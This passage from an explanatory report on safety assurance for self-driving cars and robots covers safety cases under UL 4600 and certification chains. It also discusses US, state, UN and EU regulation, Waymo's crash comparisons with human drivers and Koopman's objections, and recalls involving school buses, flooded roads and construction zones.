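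The standard also requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the developer. Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that the assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team's experts do the detailed technical assessment. An assessor could therefore confirm that every claim is linked to evidence while relying on the developer's judgement that the evidence is good. The developer doesn't have to publish the safety case or show it to another company.

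UL 4600 contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. Two robotaxi companies could therefore both conform even if one accepts ten times as many injuries as the other, provided each justifies its target. A single risk limit would make little sense because the standard also covers mining vehicles, farm machines and small drones. But knowing that a car conforms to UL 4600 is little help in judging how safe it is unless the company also discloses its target. The standard also sets no requirements for ethical decisions about when to release a product. It requires companies to address security but leaves the details outside its scope.

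ISO/TS 5083 gives more engineering detail for road vehicles. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes it as a guide to designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, with risk criteria and validation metrics. UL 4600 covers a wider range of claims, including those about infrastructure and company processes. For the robotaxi, engineers could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the driving tests and UL 4600 to check that the safety case also covers, say, the tools that analysed the results.

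### Safety performance indicators

A safety case also has to stay correct after release. UL 4600 requires developers to monitor safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds that signal when a claim in the safety case may be false. An SPI can show that a claim was wrong despite the evidence gathered for it before the assessment.

Lagging indicators measure harm and near misses directly. They include deaths, other crashes and traffic violations. Leading indicators, such as sensor malfunctions and perception errors, can give a warning before anyone gets hurt.

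Suppose 1,000 robotaxis drive a total of 300,000 miles a day, and the safety case permits one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The fleet takes about 11 months to cover that distance, so the fatal crash rate could double without anyone noticing for years. If the detector briefly loses track of a person once every 1,000 miles, that happens about 300 times a day. If an update raises this to 360, the increase of 60 is more than three times the usual random variation of about 17, so the company can detect it within a day.

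However, a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm. During a street festival, the detector could lose track of more people without the cars becoming less safe. The indicator would also miss people the detector never finds, because it counts only those the detector was tracking and then lost. Wagner and Carlan therefore want developers to keep comparing what leading indicators predict with what happens on the road.

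When an SPI crosses its threshold, the company has to find out why and may have to ground the fleet until it has updated the system or the argument. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that it is hard to decide in advance how to balance safety against keeping the service running. They also recommend linking each claim to the latest version of its evidence, so that a tool can flag every claim that a software change affects. Retraining the robotaxi's detector would flag at least the first three claims in the table. Wagner and Carlan warn that building such a "live" safety case is difficult and that companies will take time to reach the necessary rigour.

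### What companies have published

Uber's self-driving division, which operated the test car in the Tempe crash, was the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars, according to Wagner and Carlan. Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, bought the division and adopted its framework. Aurora's version has five main claims: the vehicle drives proficiently in normal operation, is fail-safe, copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, keeps improving, and comes from a trustworthy company.

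Waymo's framework instead starts from three types of hazard: architectural (the hardware platform), behavioural (driving) and operational (the service). The San Francisco power cut shows why operational hazards need their own argument, because each car that waited for remote staff was behaving as designed.

Wagner and Carlan's Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework arranges the safety argument under three headings. "Engineer It Right" covers design and testing, "Operate It Right" covers service and monitoring, and "Live It Right" covers the company's safety culture and management. The framework does not yet have a branch for security.

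Under the framework, a company may start operating its cars before it has driven them enough to prove that they are safer than human drivers. The decision rests instead on rigorous engineering, validation, a good safety culture and close monitoring, an approach called positive trust balance. One objection is that other road users take part in the remaining test without their consent. To limit this risk, the framework rules out setting low initial safety goals on the promise of fixing bugs later.

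A published framework shows only part of a safety case. Aurora released the first four levels of its argument, and Wagner and Carlan released nine levels of theirs. Aurora's published levels include the claim that its vehicle is fail-safe, but not the fault rates and test results that outsiders would need to judge that claim. Wagner and Carlan's employer, Edge Case Research, helped develop UL 4600 and advises companies on safety cases, so it benefits if more companies use them.

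### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard-analysis method STPA, objects that people who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

Her concern has a well-known precedent. In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors and officials had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005, but it missed serious fire hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

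Reviewing only the apparent failures can bias a self-driving test, because the review can reduce the number of failures but never increase it. Perception Simplex reports a manual inspection of 163 apparent misses, which concluded that all of them were detections. That conclusion may well be right, but a fairer check would also include a sample of the apparent successes.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that the format makes the reasoning visible, so critics can attack it. Wagner and Carlan invite readers to send them "assurance defeaters", which are reasons why a claim, its argument or its evidence might be wrong. UL 4600's prompts and independent assessment also help, and developers who use an SPI must specify in advance what result would count against a claim. Defenders can also reply that the alternative, a fixed set of tests, has its own bias, because developers can design a car to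 pass them.

These replies show that a safety case can include a search for faults, but not that a developer will conduct one. An assessor who only checks for completeness gives little protection against bias. A threshold set before release gives more protection because it is harder to explain away later, although the developer still chooses it. The developer could also pay a separate team to find defeaters, and require an answer to each one before release.

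### Four things that companies call "certified"

A certificate can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but its value depends on what the certifier examined.

| What the certifier or inspector examined | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A component | An operating system rated to ASIL D | Whether the machine uses it under the conditions the rating assumes |
| A process | A chip company's procedures for design and review | Whether a particular chip meets its requirements |
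| An integration | A robot maker's installation of a safety computer | Whether the rest of the robot is safe |
| A whole machine | A finished robot for a stated use | Later changes, and other uses |

A machine can have certified components and still be unsafe. In the earlier warehouse example, a truck moving at 2 m/s needed 2.4 m to stop. If the integrator sets the protective field of the truck's certified laser scanner to only 1.5 m, the scanner will work as certified, but the truck can still hit someone.

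### NVIDIA's inspection lab

NVIDIA runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which inspects how other companies have integrated its safety products. NVIDIA describes a chain with three stages:

1. NVIDIA's chip module, operating system and safety applications go through assessment before a customer uses them.
2. The lab inspects whether the customer has integrated them correctly and met the requirements for AI safety and cybersecurity. If so, it issues an inspection certificate and a report.
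3. The customer takes these to an outside certification agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the complete system.

Agility is using the lab for its humanoid robot, Digit. The inspection covers Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards that include IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. Inspectors can check whether Agility has followed the methods in TR 5469, but the document has no pass criteria, so they need another basis for deciding how many people the detector is allowed to miss.

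A supplier has good reasons to inspect integrations of its own platform. NVIDIA's engineers know which settings customers are likely to get wrong, such as a memory firewall that gives an AI program too much access. NVIDIA also says customers save time and money because they don't have to reassess the whole platform.

NVIDIA has a conflict of interest because it earns money when its customers' robots reach the market. Its inspectors may also find it harder to report a fault in NVIDIA's platform than a mistake by the customer. NVIDIA responds that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) has accredited the lab. NVIDIA (2026) quotes ANSI's president, who says the accreditation confirms the lab's competence and impartiality, but ANAB is part of ANSI, so she is endorsing her own organisation's decision.

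The accreditation is to ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies. Its 2012 edition recognises different degrees of independence. A Type A body can't design or supply the things it inspects, while a Type C body can if it keeps the roles sufficiently separate. NVIDIA's announcements don't give the lab's type, which a customer should find out before relying on its certificate.

The outside agency at the end of the chain is a more important safeguard, but only if it examines the platform as well as the customer's additions. If the first assessment missed a flaw and everyone downstream relied on that assessment, the same flaw could end up in many companies' robots. This would be a common-cause failure of the certification process. The lab had 43 member companies when Halos for Robotics launched in June 2026. To reduce the risk, the agency could repeat a few critical tests on each finished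 machine, such as injecting a double-bit memory error and measuring how long the robot takes to stop.

### Self-certification and exemptions in the United States

A certification agency's approval isn't the same as legal permission to sell or operate a machine. In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but none yet tests whether automated software drives well. The NHTSA publication *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million programme meant to help develop the first such standards.

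The equipment standards are an obstacle for cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, initially certified such a vehicle itself, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022. According to Just Auto, the agency effectively closed the investigation by granting an exemption, which required Zoox to remove or cover any claims that its vehicles met all the federal standards.

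That exemption allowed demonstrations. A second one, in force from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028, allows Zoox to run a commercial service with up to 2,500 new vehicles a year. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* waives parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes. The legal basis is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

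This finding concerns the vehicle more than the driving. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's equipment exceeds the equivalent requirements, but that the agency still wants to make sure the automated driving system "will operate appropriately" (Roy, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). Zoox must therefore report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as the technology matures.

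Tesla took a different route with its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It self-certified the car and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. One question in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. Tesla's position is that the federal rules on manual controls don't apply, according to *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026).

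If Tesla is right, the Cybercab needs no exemption and avoids the production limit and special conditions that apply to Zoox. The audit is a request for information, not a finding that Tesla broke the rules. Outsiders can't assess Tesla's reasoning because the public version of its reply to NHTSA's 21 questions contains no information (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The disagreement may matter less in future because NHTSA is rewriting many of the standards and says this may make individual exemptions unnecessary.

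### State permits and a possible federal safety case

States can set their own conditions for operation. Under California's April 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case covering hardware, software and operations. Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). In the San Francisco power cut, one crew had waited almost an hour. Some of the requirements take effect gradually.

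The mileage requirement is a modest test. Driving 100,000 miles without a serious crash shows, with 95% confidence, only that a car averages fewer than one serious crash per 33,000 miles. A safety driver may also have prevented crashes during half of those miles. California therefore relies heavily on the quality of the safety case and on the state's power to restrict a fleet's size, speed or location later.

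Companies also need a modified permit for any of seven types of change, including changes to the level of automation or the operating days. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these changes trigger additional mileage, safety-case and documentation requirements. The requirements give regulators another look at the evidence, but they may also discourage useful changes.

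A draft bill in Congress would require developers to submit a safety case to NHTSA. According to Smart Cities Dive, manufacturers could certify the safety cases themselves, and states could not regulate a vehicle with a safety case on file, except possibly through rules on vehicles already in use. The bill could leave no regulator with a duty to decide whether a safety case is good enough. A House subcommittee advanced a version called the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (Congress Docket, 2026).

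### The UN regulation and approval in Europe and China

Many countries require approval before a vehicle goes on sale. The UN forum's June 2026 package contains a UN Regulation, which lets participating countries recognise one another's approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, a common text that countries including the US and China can adopt through their own laws.

The first text, a draft numbered Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, 2026, starts a six-month period in which countries can object to it. If no more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to take effect sooner, in about a month.

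Both texts require a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, then monitor their vehicles in service, and the vehicles must record safety-related data. The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK has proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it interprets the human-driver standard. For example, a manufacturer might compare its car with a computer model of a careful driver or list how a careful driver should behave.

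The UN rules thus leave open the same question as UL 4600, but the vehicle cannot go on sale until an approval authority accepts the manufacturer's answer. The authority can demand more tests or inspect the simulation tools. Its decision still depends on its expertise, because a small authority may struggle to challenge a large carmaker's evidence.

The global text doesn't automatically change anything in the US, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the government won't copy it into federal regulations. US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case needs an assessor's judgement.

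The EU has had its own approval rules for automated driving since 2022. Manufacturers must supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks and run a safety management system, according to the European Union. In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules for authorising vehicles as self-driving, licensing operators and monitoring vehicles in use. As of July 2026, the government still had to write much of the detailed legislation, according to Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026).

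China's industry ministry also approves vehicle models before sale. In December 2025, it gave its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars to two models, which could use their automated driving systems only on specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the cities where they operate.

### Machinery law for robots

Forklifts and humanoid robots in European workplaces come under machinery law. The EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, declare that the machines conform and apply the CE mark. But for certain high-risk products, they must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has designated to assess conformity.

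These products include safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines that contain such systems. A humanoid's learned person detector could fall into this group if it triggers a protective stop, as could the cameras that control when a forklift's protection is muted. It is less clear whether "self-evolving behaviour" covers a model that stops learning before release, as most safety-related models do. If it doesn't, a manufacturer might be able to approve its own detector, even though a model with fixed weights can consistently miss certain people.

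The regulation also covers substantial changes after sale. A company takes on the manufacturer's duties if it modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and so makes new protective measures necessary. A warehouse operator that connects ceiling cameras to an existing forklift and lets them switch off its scanner could become legally responsible for assessing the result.

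In the US, no federal agency approves an industrial robot's safety functions before sale, and workplace law places much of the responsibility on the employer. A warehouse operator may therefore have to judge a supplier's certificates that no regulator has examined.

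## What operating records show

Once a fleet has driven far enough, its crash records can show whether it performs as its safety case predicted. Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes the driverless mileage needed for this comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's Safety Impact data hub.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

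Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The hub's percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

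The Waymo counts come from crash reports that NHTSA requires companies running automated vehicles to file. For the most serious category, Waymo also requests the police report and counts the crash if officers recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. The human benchmarks come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. The benchmarks leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

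Human drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the any-injury benchmark to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other two benchmarks, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are.

Location can matter even more. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 serious crashes per million miles in a city centre and 0.1 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles in the centre. Their average is 0.18. For robotaxis that drive four-fifths of their miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.42, more than twice as high. Waymo adjusts for location within each city, but it can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages.

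With only three serious crashes, the estimated reduction is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the count is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of about 85% to 99% from the benchmark of 58. This range accounts for chance but not for errors in the benchmark.

The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo's cars had 15. Human drivers would have had about 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had 88, almost half of their total. The hub's totals combine crashes in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead with crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Separate figures would help show whether unnecessary braking causes many of these crashes.

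Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, although Waymo cautioned that such crashes were few. In Waymo's update at 170 million miles, the reduction was 92%.

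The best independent evidence is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They found 64, which is 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance in the Waymo count. There were 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

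IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo's hub lists 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because they cover different periods and IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property.

### How many miles are enough?

If crashes occur at random at an average rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

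*r* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The US death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles. To show that a fleet is no worse, a company would need

3 ÷ (1.26 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 240 million miles

without a death. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, which appears in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, the distance is about 250 million miles. Showing that the fleet has half the human rate takes twice as far. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers published similar limits almost a quarter of a century before a RAND Corporation paper applied them to cars.

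Waymo's cars have driven more than 240 million miles, but this bound doesn't apply to them because they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them. The victim's car then bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), this crash made up a third of the statistical case in a report claiming that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers.

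Three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would give a 95% range of about 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. That range includes the national death rate, so you couldn't tell from that count whether the cars were better or worse than average. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes rural roads and freeways and is based on deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes.

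Waymo agrees that it lacks the miles to judge deaths separately. It points instead to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulation represents the cars and the people around them.

Waymo also has too little data from Atlanta, a new city for its cars, to show whether they have fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes figures showing no such crashes there, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 30% of the time.

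### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated. He argues that it will take years to find out how robotaxis affect safety at scale, and that Waymo's results don't apply to other companies.

One of Koopman's main objections, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), is that every software update or change in where the cars operate could invalidate previous experience. Combining miles from many software versions gives an average that can hide a bad version. Suppose a new release makes serious crashes 30 times as frequent, so that the cars become more dangerous than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have about four more serious crashes in three weeks, but the cumulative reduction in serious crashes would still be about 88%.

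Waymo's fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles on a single software release without a serious crash to show that the release's serious-crash rate is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. That would take three and a half weeks. Showing the same for deaths would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

Waymo replies that studies of automatic emergency braking also combine different versions, and that it evaluates each release before using it. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring past benefits but a weak basis for predicting how the next release will behave. A better answer is that Waymo's total of serious crashes stayed at three from April to June 2026, while its cars drove about 51 million miles. These figures come from comparing its latest totals with those to March. Human drivers would have had about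 eight serious crashes over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of no new serious crashes would have been about 1 in 3,000. Some recent cases may be missing, however, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

Koopman also objects that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers injury rates because nobody is inside to get hurt. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the benefit, but it can't explain most of it. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with a deployed airbag fell by the same 82% as injury crashes. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%.

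The human baseline is harder to settle because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A robotaxi could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person, and nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with it. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers overall and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models. This suggests that newer vehicles account for little of the difference, but the comparison doesn't separate out impaired drivers.

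Koopman's objection about risk passed to other people is stronger. Waymo counts a crash if another car hits a robotaxi that stopped unexpectedly, but if two other cars collide while swerving around the robotaxi, it leaves the crash out of the comparison because police data don't include vehicles that nothing touched. The method treats humans and robotaxis alike, but it would miss any extra crashes that robotaxis cause in this way.

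Crash rates also omit delays to emergency crews, such as those in the San Francisco power cut. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that delayed an ambulance during the response to a mass shooting, until a police officer got in and moved the car. It also reports that in its first nine months in Austin, Waymo called 911 nearly 99 times for passengers who had passed out or couldn't leave the car.

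Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of rare quirks into regular problems. A fault that appears once in 100 million miles would occur about twice a year in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, and about every two and a half weeks in a fleet ten times as large.

### The school-bus recall

Recalls can show which safety layers failed even when nobody was hurt. In the US, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

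| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys a new software release across its fleet |
| September 22 | Field monitoring picks up the first known case |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and find the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| December 10 | Waymo files a recall |
| January 12, 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
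| November 9, 2026 | NHTSA announces a review of whether the remedy worked |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had a feature that kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

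Nothing had malfunctioned, so hardware monitors could not have helped. A checker that looks only for obstacles would also have let the car proceed if the lane ahead was clear. Waymo's onboard validation layer should have stopped it, because Waymo says this layer checks every trajectory against traffic laws. The recall report doesn't explain why the layer did not stop the cars. It may have relied on the same mistaken prediction, which would be a common-cause failure.

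Tests before release should have found the fault too. A simulated test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed it, because the error came afterwards. Monitoring after release found it through a rising event rate, the kind of change a safety performance indicator is meant to catch. But the update was not finished until about eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

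Waymo updated its cars to prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of the way. But most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off, as the district had requested.

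At least one later incident involved a different layer, remote assistance. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly on January 12 and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

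The wrong answer removed a protection that the car had applied correctly, much as a missed detection could mute the forklift's scanner in the trailer example. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm the answer before the car moves. Cars would then sometimes wait for a bus with no active signals, but that is usually the safer mistake. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers set a low standard here.

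Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is a good sign but weak evidence that the remedy worked, because police don't catch every violation and the period includes the summer holidays.

None of this would have changed Waymo's injury figures. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, by Junko Yoshida and Koopman, argues that an automated vehicle must avoid reckless driving even if it is good or lucky enough not to crash. Passing a bus while a child is crossing is an example of such reckless driving.

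### Flooded roads and construction zones

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. The error was in the car's response to the hazard it had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from roads likely to flood. This was a quick way to reduce the risk while engineers worked on the software, but it depends on predicting which roads will flood.

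In another recall, the first remedy was too narrow. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to the software failing to recognise construction zones, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

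Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June. Seven cars made the same mistake in one day, which is a common-cause failure because every car in the fleet runs the same software. The 95% reduction in serious crashes provides no evidence about this risk because the comparison excludes freeways.

### What other companies publish

Outsiders can't calculate reliable crash rates for other robotaxi companies because federal rules don't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive or whether a human driver was on board for those miles. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies. Without mileage data, Zoox's 10 crashes could reflect careful driving or a small fleet.

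The crash reports also need a lot of cleaning. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates, then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as the automation being off. Only 22% of the remaining 736 were serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Before a 2025 rule change, companies had to report a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park. Comparing the raw totals with police-reported crashes involving human drivers therefore makes robotaxis look far more dangerous than they are.

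*Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a blog post, repeats a press claim that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crash four times as often as human drivers. The service used safety monitors, so this figure doesn't measure driverless performance. It is also unreliable without official mileage and a careful match between crash reports for robotaxis and human drivers, but it is a reason to ask Tesla for data.

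Even less is public about robots. In the US, employers must report deaths and certain severe injuries at work, but robot makers have no equivalent of the federal crash-reporting order for automated vehicles. A useful record would give the hours robots worked near people and the number of contacts, falls, missed detections and protective stops. Without the hours, a low injury count could just mean that the robots spent little time near people.

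To show from experience alone that its humanoids have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, a company would need about three million hours without such a failure. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take 18 months to reach that total. Hours behind a fence, where Digit works today, would count towards the reliability of the motors and computers, but they would provide almost no evidence about how well the robots detect people.
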